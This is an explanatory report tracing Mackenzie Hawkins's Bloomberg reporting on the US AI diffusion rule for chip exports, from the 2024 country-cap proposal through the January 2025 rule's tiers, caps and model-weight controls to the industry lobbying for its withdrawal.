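# Mackenzie Hawkins's reporting on the AI diffusion rule, from country caps to rescission

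## What did Hawkins report about country caps in 2024?

The AI diffusion rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was a US regulation that limited exports of AI chips to most countries. Data centres use these chips to train and run AI models. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, the Trump administration decided to drop it in May 2025, and it was removed from the regulations in November 2026. One of its main features was the country cap, a limit on the total computing power that companies could export to a single country. Bloomberg News reporter Mackenzie Hawkins wrote in October 2024 that officials were discussing such caps, and later broke or advanced much of the news about the policy, often with colleagues.

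Hawkins joined Bloomberg's municipal finance team, which covers borrowing by states and cities, as a recent Yale graduate and former editor in chief of the Yale Daily News, according to *Bloomberg hires Hawkins to cover the bond market* (2022) by Chris Roush, who writes about business journalists for the site Talking Biz News. Hawkins then covered economic policy in Congress and the Biden administration. In March 2024, Hawkins moved to the technology team to cover semiconductors and industrial policy, Roush (2024) reported in *Hawkins to cover semiconductors for Bloomberg*. The beat included factories, subsidies and export controls. Fortune, which republishes Bloomberg stories, lists pieces by Hawkins on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's plant in Arizona and on Intel's deal to make chips for the US military.

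### Chip controls before October 2024

An export licence is the government permission a seller needs to ship a controlled item abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules on which items need a licence for which destinations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put advanced AI chips under export control because the processors that train commercial chatbots can also be used in weapons laboratories. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's summary, quotes the bureau's concern that China was "rapidly developing exascale supercomputing capabilities" with military uses. (An exascale machine performs at least a billion billion calculations a second.) On 7 October 2022 BIS therefore restricted China's ability both to buy high-end chips and to make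 them, according to the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

A ban on sales to one country encourages diversion, the movement of chips to a forbidden buyer through a third country. To counter this, the administration widened the controls in October 2023. It extended the licence requirement to another 43 countries and blocked sales to any foreign unit of a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The Taipei Times (2023) gave two motives for blocking those sales: to stop smuggling, and to stop Chinese parent companies from using the chips remotely. Remote use is the harder problem, because a Chinese firm can get computing power by renting time on a data centre in Abu Dhabi, without any chips crossing a border. The newspaper also traced the extension to more countries to a letter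 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had received that August, restricting shipments of its A100 and H100 processors to some Middle Eastern countries.

The 2023 rules let companies keep selling to the added countries with a licence, but licences came slowly. Hawkins and King (2024), in *US Officials Rein In AI Chip Sales to Middle East*, reported on 30 May that officials had slowed approvals for large shipments to the region by Nvidia and AMD during a national security review. The review was meant to produce a strategy for advanced chips overseas, including who would manage and secure the sites that housed them. The report already contained most of the elements of the October story: the Gulf, the fear of Chinese access through local data centres, and an administration that delayed licences while it looked for a better policy.

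A Bloomberg newsletter of 9 October 2024, *US chips for limited sale*, described the effects of the delay. It is signed only "Mackenzie in Washington", so Hawkins is the likely author. The newsletter reported that the controls had largely stopped "chunks of the world" from importing high-end processors. Microsoft had announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, with the support of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Five months later, a top Microsoft official was still saying that Washington needed to get comfortable with chip shipments to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Kenya. Vietnam was caught in the licence slowdown even though it was one of eight countries that the US government had picked to help strengthen chip supply chains. Cerebras, a chip startup that drew 87% of its revenue from G42, devoted two full pages of its share-offering prospectus to the risks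 of export controls.

BIS partly eased the licensing requirement on 30 September 2024 by opening its validated end user (VEU) programme to data centres. Under the programme, BIS approves a foreign company in advance to receive controlled goods. According to Friedland (2024), in the newsletter of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a data centre must apply, pass a review, and agree to on-site inspections and new reporting duties. Suppliers can then ship to it under a general authorisation, without a licence for each delivery. According to Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024), the authorisation covers only the items listed in the data centre's entry, at the name and address given there, and data centres in China and other arms-embargoed countries cannot apply. The approved site's home government must also give security assurances.

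Early reactions were divided. A spokesperson for the Republicans on the House China Select Committee told the newsletter that Beijing had "repeatedly" exploited such arrangements and that the government should scrap them. Geoffrey Gertz, a former Biden official at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wondered whether foreign buyers would be reassured by the prospect of access or would fear that the US government meant to involve itself in every deal.

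### The story of 14–15 October 2024

Five days after that newsletter, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a more restrictive policy. The Korea Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia AI chips exports to some countries* (2024), a Reuters summary, dates the report to Monday 14 October. Bloomberg Law published an updated version, *US Discusses Capping Nvidia AI Chip Sales to Some Countries* (2024), the next day. Republished copies often lack a byline, but Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy credit the story to Hawkins alone both times they cite it in the notes to *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (2024).

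Hawkins reported that Biden administration officials had discussed capping sales of advanced AI chips to specific countries by limiting export licences, in the interest of national security. They were mainly considering Persian Gulf states, which increasingly wanted data centres and had the money to build them. According to the full text, published in The Spokesman-Review as *US weighs capping exports of AI chips from Nvidia and AMD*, the idea had gained traction in the preceding weeks and would build on the September scheme for data centres.

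Under a licence requirement, officials judge each application on the buyer's identity and security arrangements. A country cap also limits the national total, so a well-guarded data centre could be refused chips because other buyers in the same country had used up the allowance. Hawkins did not report the size of the cap, its unit of measurement or which countries it would cover, and it remained open whether deliveries to approved data centres would count towards the total. Friedland described the caps and the VEU scheme together as "an attempt to thread the needle" by keeping a lucrative trade going while keeping the chips out of the wrong hands.

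Hawkins reported several reasons for the interest in caps. The oldest was concern about diversion to China, which was behind the existing restrictions on more than 40 countries. Some officials had also come to see licences, especially for Nvidia's chips, as diplomatic leverage that could, for example, get a foreign company to cut its ties with China in return for access. The newsletter had cited G42's divestment from China as a case where this worked.

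The other reasons concerned what the buyers might do. Tarun Chhabra, senior director of technology at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, had asked at a forum in June how countries with "a really robust internal surveillance apparatus" would use AI to extend it. At the same event, his colleague Maher Bitar raised the counterintelligence risks to American personnel abroad. A Gulf state could raise both concerns even if it kept every chip inside its borders and denied China any access. These concerns are a better argument for a cap than diversion is, because inspections can catch a missing chip but can do little about a government that uses lawfully bought chips to watch its own citizens.

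Chhabra and Bitar are the only officials Hawkins quoted by name. They spoke four months before the story and did not mention caps, and Chhabra named no country. Their remarks are good evidence of how the National Security Council thought about AI abroad, but the story relied on unnamed sources for the existence of the cap proposal.

### The split over Huawei

Everyone in Hawkins's account accepted that Chinese chips trailed the best American ones, but officials disagreed about how aggressively to use that lead. They argued over how long it would last, and in particular over Huawei, the Chinese technology company trying to build an alternative to Nvidia's processors.

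One camp thought a serious rival was a distant possibility, so foreign buyers had nowhere else to go and Washington should use its strong position now to restrict exports and extract commitments. The other camp worried that restrictions would help a rival emerge. A Gulf ministry that could not get enough Nvidia chips, or that tired of the conditions, might buy Huawei's as soon as they were good enough, presumably with fewer conditions, and the United States would then lose the customer and its leverage. The newsletter described the same division and gave another reason for it: those who favoured tighter limits also tended to doubt other countries' promises to loosen their ties with Beijing.

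Both positions are coherent, and the choice between them depends on how many competitive chips Huawei could make and by when, which neither Hawkins nor the officials said. Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had been publicly dismissive, calling a Huawei chip "years behind what we have" in the headline of an earlier story by Hawkins, Alicia Diaz and others, on the Fortune list. But that lead does not settle the matter, because a buyer who cannot get the best chip will compare the second-best with having none. In November 2024, Dent and Rumley set out four options for the Gulf, from lifting controls altogether to a complete ban. They linked the reported cap to the third, under which the government would deny licences unless the buyer met strict safeguards. They warned that some Gulf states might regard this as an infringement of sovereignty and turn to other suppliers, possibly US adversaries.

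In the UAE, the country with the most at stake, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, seemed unbothered in public. "I don't think it's anything new," he told reporters in Dubai on 15 October, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *UAE AI Firm's CEO Shrugs Off Possible Cap on Nvidia Chip Sales* (2024). Investors were a little less calm, and Nvidia's shares fell more than 1.5% in early trading on the Tuesday after closing at a record on the Monday.

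### How to read "people familiar with the matter"

Hawkins attributed the cap proposal to "people familiar with the matter" who described private discussions on condition of anonymity. Readers can tell from this that more than one person spoke and that the reporter knows who they are, but not where they work, how close they were to the decision or what they wanted. Officials may describe a draft to a journalist to stir up opposition if they dislike it, or to see how the market and allies react if they like it. These motives don't make the description false, but they can affect which parts of a debate reach the public.

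Such sourcing can establish that a discussion is taking place, but it is much weaker evidence about how the discussion will end. Hawkins was careful about the outcome, reporting that deliberations were "in early stages" and fluid. She wrote that a comprehensive policy might be difficult to deliver in the final months of Biden's term, would be challenging to enforce, and would be a major test of US diplomatic relationships. BIS, Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, and Intel did not respond. The National Security Council declined to discuss the talks and pointed to a recent joint statement with the UAE on the promise and risks of AI.

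The Reuters summary and Friedland's newsletter both attributed the news to Bloomberg, so they added no independent support for it. Dent and Rumley cited Hawkins but described a cap on exports to "select entities", whereas Hawkins had written of countries.

A draft can change for ordinary bureaucratic reasons. Several departments have a say in export policy, and they want different things. The committee that rules on VEU applications, for instance, has members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Companies and foreign governments also lobby, and officials run out of time. Six weeks after the October story, Hawkins (2024) reported in *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* that the administration was preparing a separate set of controls, milder than some it had considered earlier. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls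 Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) warned more bluntly that the draft it described "could change substantially or be shelved entirely".

Officials expanded the October 2024 cap proposal and finished a policy a week before Biden left office. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applied the cap well beyond the Gulf, to countries outside a circle of close allies.

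## What did the January 2025 rule do, and did it match the advance report?

*Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push* (Hawkins and Leonard, 2025) described most of what was in the AI diffusion rule five days before the government announced it. Hawkins wrote the story with Jenny Leonard, a Bloomberg colleague. An updated version, Bloomberg Law's *Biden to Further Limit Nvidia AI Chip Exports in Final Push* (2025), is dated 8 January.

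They reported that the administration wanted to limit sales of data-centre AI chips by country and by company. A small group of allies would keep nearly unrestricted access, adversaries would get almost nothing, and most countries would each face a cap on the computing power they could receive. Officials hoped to concentrate AI development in friendly nations and to get businesses elsewhere to adopt American standards. Nvidia and the chip industry's trade association objected in the same story.

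Like the October story on country caps, this one relied on anonymous sources, but it was far more specific. Hawkins and Leonard gave the number of allies, the size of the cap and the percentages that large data-centre companies would have to meet. They also reported that the rule could come out as soon as Friday, and the Office of the Federal Register posted the text for public inspection that day, 10 January, according to a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025). BIS announced the rule on Monday 13 January, and it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, two days later.

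### From the Gulf to most of the world

In October, officials had been thinking mainly of a few Persian Gulf states. The January rule set a ceiling for every country that was neither a close ally nor under a US arms embargo. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of these countries at approximately 120. Because the group consisted of all remaining countries, counting United Nations members gives a figure nearer 150.

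The purpose had widened too. Diversion to China and domestic surveillance, both prominent in October, were still among the reasons, but neither explains a limit on chips for Portugal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a broader argument in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule's official text. Earlier controls had dealt with chips going to dangerous buyers, for whom even small quantities mattered. BIS now wanted to restrict large quantities going to almost everyone else, because training the most advanced AI models takes large clusters of chips. By controlling where those clusters were built, it could influence where the models were trained. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the rule would ensure that infrastructure for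 training frontier AI "remains in the United States and closely allied countries".

### Who was in each tier

The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for sales BIS considered safe. The tier numbers are shorthand for three groups of countries in the regulation.

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it chose them because their governments had taken measures to stop diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Buyers in these places generally needed no licence, but they had to sign a one-off certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies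 from outside the group, or to rent them to such companies for training the most powerful models.

The exception depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it was located, so the Paris branch of an Emirati company could not use it.

Tier 3 covered Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, about two dozen places including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its near-ban for these places and for their companies' data centres abroad.

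Every other country was in Tier 2. That put Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore in the same group as Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

### The country cap and the exemption for small orders

A company could apply for an ordinary licence to ship chips to a Tier 2 country. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for that country reached a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million. After that, its policy was to refuse applications. The cap was a single total for 2025 to 2027. Chips shipped before 2025 did not count towards it, and chips that failed, got lost or moved elsewhere were subtracted from it.

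The cap was set in TPP, a measure of computing power, so a country could buy fewer chips if it chose more powerful ones. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The cap of 790 million TPP therefore allowed about 50,000 H100s.

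All Tier 2 countries had the same cap, so India could import no more under it than Malta. A government could get its cap raised by up to 100% if it gave Washington security assurances about the chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, puts the doubled cap at roughly 100,000 high-end processors. The regulation's list of countries that had given such assurances was empty on publication day.

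BIS also tried to stop companies from reserving a share of the cap for chips they might never buy. Each licence application had to include a purchase order or a firm contract, and licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four.

Small orders were outside this system. Each buyer outside Tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, provided that neither it nor its parent company was headquartered in Tier 3. BIS considered this amount well below what a developer would need to train a leading model.

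The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and obtain a certificate stating that the buyer was still under its limit. They also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its announcement that these orders did not count towards the country cap. Thirty unrelated buyers who each used their full allowance would therefore import more computing power in one year than the cap permitted in three. The cap mattered most to a buyer who wanted tens of thousands of chips in one place.

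### Universal and national VEU status

Such a buyer could apply for validated end user (VEU) status if it was willing to accept the conditions. In October it had been an open question whether chips for approved companies would count towards a country's cap. Under the rule they did not, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a page of questions and answers.

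BIS split the data-centre VEU programme it had opened in September 2024 into two. Universal status was for companies with headquarters in Tier 1. One approval let them build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, within three limits:

- at most 25% of the company's AI computing power could be outside Tier 1;
- at most 7% could be in any single Tier 2 country;
- a US company also had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

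A US company with computing power equal to one million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put at most 250,000 outside Tier 1, with no more than 70,000 in any one Tier 2 country, so using the full 250,000 would require sites in at least four Tier 2 countries. If it did that and kept only 500,000 at home, the remaining 250,000 would have to go to other Tier 1 countries. Even with these limits, the company could install more chips in a Tier 2 country such as Kenya than the country cap allowed all ordinary licence applicants there combined.

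Because the limits were percentages, a company at its 25% limit had to add three chips in Tier 1 for every one it added elsewhere. The percentages also favoured larger companies, because a company with only 100,000 H100s could put no more than 7,000 in a single Tier 2 country.

National status was open to companies from anywhere outside Tier 3, but each approval covered one country. Several companies could hold national status in the same country, each with its own limit, which rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set the limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

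| Limit | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with full government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National VEU, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National VEU, last quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National VEU, last quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
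| National VEU, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The figures convert so neatly that the drafters probably started from a number of H100s and worked back to TPP.

In return, approved companies had to run data centres that met the US government's standard for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data. Core server areas could have no windows, and each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. They also had to vet staff for ties to Tier 3 governments and account for their chips twice a year. Applicants for national status had to give BIS a list of customers as well, and show they could verify that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers.

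The rule required a VEU to show that it had eliminated any dependence on advanced AI chips made by companies from China or other Tier 3 countries. This formalized the diplomatic leverage discussed in October, since a Gulf company could not hold VEU status while relying on Huawei's processors.

Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication. The strictest data-centre security conditions had a deadline of 15 January 2026. But BIS began counting chips against the country caps on 13 January 2025, so licences issued during the grace period used up part of a country's allowance. The May deadline never took effect in practice because BIS told its officials not to enforce the requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records.

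### The first export controls on model weights

The January 2025 rule also placed the first US export controls on model weights, the numerical parameters an AI model learns in training. Copying the weights of a powerful model is a way to get it without the chips needed to train one. Weights can fit on ordinary storage devices, and a thief can send copies anywhere. Anyone who holds them can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with, for example, a biological weapon.

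The control covered closed models, whose developers have not published the weights, if they were trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations. BIS chose training compute as a rough proxy for capability. It did not control models below that threshold because companies already stored them around the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security showed how to count operations using a very simple model with *N* parameters. Processing one piece of training data takes 2*N* operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes another 4*N*. Training on *D* pieces of data therefore takes 6*ND* operations. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion pieces of data.

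By default, BIS would deny licences to send such weights to companies headquartered outside Tier 1. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could hold them without a licence, even at a site in a Tier 2 country, if the site met the security conditions. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. It did not restrict remote use, because the weights stayed where they were. A customer in Brazil, for example, could still send questions to a model in Virginia.

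Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were exempt. BIS judged that "for now" their benefits outweighed their risks. Small companies and independent researchers, including AI safety researchers, relied on them, and the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. BIS knew of no open-weight model that had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

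The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal weights when better ones were free. The threshold for control would therefore rise whenever a developer anywhere published a stronger open model, and some closed models would no longer be covered.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular use, needed its own rule because a company could otherwise download an open model, improve it greatly in private and claim the exemption for the result. BIS let companies add up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to an open model, or 25% of the training operations if that was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulation itself has 2.5 × 10²⁵.) No open model was known to be above 10²⁶ operations at the time, so the fixed limit was the one that applied.

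Suppose a company took an open model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and added 3 × 10²⁵ of its own. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁶, would be over the threshold, and the added training would be over the allowance. If the company kept the new weights private, the rule would control them unless some open model was more capable. If the company added only 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be exactly 10²⁶, but the model would stay exempt.

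A separate allowance let validated end users fine-tune controlled closed models outside Tier 1, with up to 25% of the operations used to train the original. They still needed permission to train such models there.

### How the report compared with the rule

| Point | Hawkins and Leonard, 8 January | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Three tiers | Three groups of countries, divided in the same way |
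| Close allies | 18, plus the US | 18, plus the US |
| Tier 3 | China, Macau and arms-embargoed countries | The same |
| Country cap | About 50,000 GPUs, 2025–2027 | 790 million TPP, 2025–2027; up to double with assurances |
| Small orders | Not mentioned | Exempt up to 26.9 million TPP a year |
| Universal VEU | 25%, 7% and 50% limits | The same |
| National VEU | Higher limits that grow over time, outside the country cap | The same, with a figure for each period |
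| Model weights | Limits on powerful closed models; open-weight models exempt | The same, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations |

Hawkins and Leonard got every number right in their advance report. They also correctly described how national VEU status would let a company avoid the country cap, and all five allies they named were on the final list.

The most important omission from the 8 January story was the exemption for small orders. A reader could have concluded that a university in Chile wanting 200 processors would have to compete for a share of the national cap, when it would need no licence. The story also left out the possible doubling of the cap and the four months companies were given to comply. All three made the rule milder than the report suggested. The published documents don't show whether the sources didn't mention them, the reporters ran out of space, or officials added them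 late.

The report was less exact on model weights. It gave no compute threshold, and it said open-weight models give the public access to "underlying code", when their developers in fact publish the parameters. Hawkins and Leonard also reported, citing a single source ("one of the people"), that the weight controls would not apply to companies with universal VEU status. This was only partly right. These companies needed no licence to store controlled weights at their own sites in Tier 2, but they had to meet the security conditions there and could not train a new controlled model outside Tier 1 without permission.

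## Who fought the rule, who defended it, and how was it dropped?

Nvidia attacked the AI diffusion rule on the day BIS announced it, calling it a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret" in a statement on its website. Ned Finkle, the vice president who signed the statement, argued that the rule would control hardware already found in gaming PCs, which would weaken American companies without making the country safer. He also praised the first Trump administration's approach to AI, a week before Trump returned to office.

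John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade group, objected mainly to the timing. In *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), he said officials had rushed out a major change days before a new president took office, without meaningful input from industry. He expected American companies to lose important markets to their competitors. Companies repeated that prediction throughout the next four months of lobbying, usually naming China as the winner.

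### What companies and allies wanted

Nvidia and Oracle wanted the rule fully repealed, while Microsoft and Amazon wanted changes, according to Hawkins and Leonard (2025). Their Bloomberg story of 25 March, *Tech Titans, Foreign Leaders Urge Trump to Rethink AI*, drew on interviews with more than a dozen people.

Oracle, which rents out computing power from its data centres, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. Hawkins and Leonard reported that the project would probably exceed the 7% limit for a single Tier 2 country. That limit was tighter for companies with less computing power overall.

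Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the chip newsletter SemiAnalysis, summed up the difference in their subtitle as "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears". The claim of regulatory capture is doubtful, because Microsoft had lobbied against the rule alongside Nvidia and Oracle before it was published, according to Dangor (2025), in *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker ‘looks forward’ to Trump’s return*.

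Oracle's executive vice president Ken Glueck made the longest public case for repeal. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, published on 5 January, before the rule's text was out, Glueck (2025) argued that the rule would regulate ordinary cloud computing worldwide to catch a few very large data centres that nobody could hide. A month later, in *America Last?*, Glueck (2025) objected to the percentages. He argued that a given number of chips in a country is either dangerous or it isn't, yet a company could earn the right to export more by installing video-game chips in the United States. The objection is fair if the percentages were meant to measure danger, but they were also meant to keep most computing power in the United States, and tying exports to what a company builds at home makes sense for that purpose.

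Glueck also divided 25% by 7% and concluded that the limits shrank the Tier 2 market to about three and a half countries. That holds only for a company that puts the maximum 7% in each country, and a company could instead put 1% in each of 25 countries.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked for less. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published on 27 February, he supported the security standards for data centres and the safeguards against diversion, but asked the administration to remove the caps and stop putting friendly countries in a second tier. He wrote that customers in those countries now doubted that Microsoft could supply the computing power they would need later. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the same day that the United States would give up business and relationships to countries that could provide the chips. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft,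 Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* carried both appeals. Hawkins assisted with that story but had no byline.

Google supported the rule's security goals but objected that it placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. It made this objection in *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), a submission on the government's planned AI strategy.

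The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) filed the chip industry's detailed objections in April, a month early, because the comment period ended on 15 May, the day companies would have to start complying. It argued that a fixed cap would encourage companies to apply early and for too much, partly to shut out competitors, and that India and Luxembourg should not have the same cap. It also described a problem that the drafters may not have foreseen. A separate rule, published a day after the diffusion rule, told exporters to presume that wafers and unpackaged chips made with advanced processes were for data centres. Chips cross several borders during manufacturing and packaging, and the association calculated that the same computing power could count against the caps repeatedly. A country with a big packaging industry could then exhaust its cap on chips that would never be used there.

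The association wrote that more than twenty NATO members were in Tier 2, but the number was 19. They included Poland, the ally that complained most loudly. President Andrzej Duda said Poland had ended up in "the second basket", in a translation by Small Wars Journal (2025). Deputy digital minister Dariusz Standerski said Poland was using less than 10% of its new limit, in an interview reported by Notes from Poland (2025). The immediate harm was therefore to Poland's standing. In March, Standerski said the Biden administration had never given a specific reason for the ranking and that his government had raised it with Vice President JD Vance in Paris, according to a wire story on Froggyweb, a radio station's site.

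Israel had similar complaints. Hawkins and Leonard reported that both governments feared for their supply of chips and worried that investors would build AI projects elsewhere. Investors could do so long before a country reached its cap, since a company planning a data centre for 2028 has to guess how many chips it will be allowed to install.

### How ITI came to back withdrawal

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, had to speak for technology companies that disagreed about the remedy. It first objected to the procedure, joining the Semiconductor Industry Association and other groups in a letter, published by the National Foreign Trade Council (2025), that asked Biden to stop issuing last-minute rules without consulting industry. ITI's president, Jason Oxman, had also written to congressional leaders on the eve of the announcement. Dangor recounts that Oxman asked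 them to overturn the rule if the Trump administration did not.

By the time of the March story, ITI was backing withdrawal of the rule. Its first complaint had been that officials wrote the rule without consultation, so it made sense to ask them to withdraw it and consult. Withdrawal probably also suited ITI's divided membership, since companies could support a fresh start without agreeing on what should come next.

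Republicans in Congress took up the demand in April. Senators including Pete Ricketts and Roger Wicker asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before 15 May, according to *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from Senator Roger Wicker's office. House members followed on 30 April with a letter, published by Representative McCormick's office (2025), calling for the rule to be either withdrawn or fundamentally changed.

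### The case for the rule

The best argument for a worldwide rule was that it would leave smugglers fewer places to go. After the 2023 controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, predicted that controls on Southeast Asia would shift the trade again, perhaps to India or Latin America.

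Supporters also cared where the largest data centres stood, even if no chip ever reached China. Governments can attract data centres with subsidies and light regulation, and they gain some power over them once they are built. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compared the danger with the earlier loss of solar panel and battery manufacturing. Anthropic defended the rule more strongly than any other company. It did not sell chips or run a worldwide cloud business, so the caps threatened its revenue less than Nvidia's or Oracle's.

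Some lawmakers still wanted to keep AI infrastructure in the United States after the rule was dropped. In July, a bipartisan appeal published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) called the rule too complicated but asked for a replacement that kept the "center of gravity" of AI infrastructure in the country. In August, a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, endorsed the Commerce Department's goal of keeping more than half of the world's AI computing power in the United States.

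Large buyers also had to accept security conditions in return for chips, the part of the rule Microsoft wanted to keep. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, pointed out that the same bargain gave Washington leverage over countries China was courting, because companies there that wanted approved status had a reason to drop Chinese suppliers. Without a general restriction, American officials would have had less to offer in most of the world, because buyers there could already get the chips.

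Even defenders of the rule saw a loophole in its exemption for small orders. The yearly allowance of 1,700 H100s was worth roughly $40 million by Anthropic's estimate, and a smuggler could place several orders just under the limit. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold, a request it had also made in March without naming a figure, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment suggested about 300 H100s, doubling each year for three years to allow for better chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the exemption would become too small. Some of its members' products had become nearly four times as powerful in two years, so a threshold fixed in computing power would exempt fewer and fewer chips. Carnegie's proposal partly answers both complaints, since it starts low and would pass the original limit in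 the third year, when it reached 2,400.

### Would buyers have turned to Huawei?

Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that buyers who could not get American chips would turn to Chinese ones. Smith compared the danger to the rapid rise of Chinese suppliers in 5G mobile networks a decade earlier.

For 2025 the comparison was weak, because Huawei did not have enough chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to buyers in China. Even if Huawei had exported every one, and each had matched an H100, they would have filled the caps of only four Tier 2 countries. Kessler also warned against complacency, since China was spending heavily to make more and better chips. Glueck conceded in February that Chinese chips "may be inferior for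 now", but thought buyers could compensate by using more of them, which would have required even more chips from Huawei when it was already short of them.

Most buyers would also have had no reason to switch. The Carnegie Endowment noted that most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips, roughly the size of a country cap. But India would probably have reached its cap quickly, so Carnegie recommended a higher one. It also supported dropping the 7% limit and moving Israel, Switzerland and the whole EU, including Poland, into the favoured group. Carnegie's analysts thought the rule's basic structure was sound, but their recommendations included most of the changes Microsoft wanted.

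The warning is more convincing over a longer period. Carnegie described foreign competition in cloud services, especially from China, as "latent but real", and thought it could surge if the United States restricted its own companies too tightly. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from CSIS, a third Washington think tank, described how this might happen. Tier 2 countries would gradually build modest AI industries of their own, good enough to leave them less dependent, without openly defying Washington. They might also favour open-weight models, which the export controls did not cover. Caps that had little effect on a country's purchases in 2025 could still affect what its government chose to fund.

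Both sides cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had released a strong model in January 2025. Glueck took the release as a sign that customers who were denied American technology could run good Chinese models on Chinese clouds. Anthropic replied that DeepSeek had probably trained on advanced chips, some of them bought before the controls took effect, and that Chinese developers said the chip shortage was their main constraint. DeepSeek's success shows that a Chinese company could build a competitive model, but it is little evidence either way on the disputed question of whether Huawei could equip data centres in Brazil or India.

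### From revision to repeal

The Trump administration at first meant to keep some version of the rule. In *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden’s chip controls over China*, Hawkins, Koc and Leonard (2025) reported on 24 February that the White House was discussing how to "streamline and strengthen" it. Some officials wanted to lower the 1,700-chip threshold, which would have required licences for more sales. The idea therefore already had support inside the government when Anthropic made its request two weeks later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had expressed optimism about a lighter approach, but at least some of the changes under discussion would have made the rule stricter.

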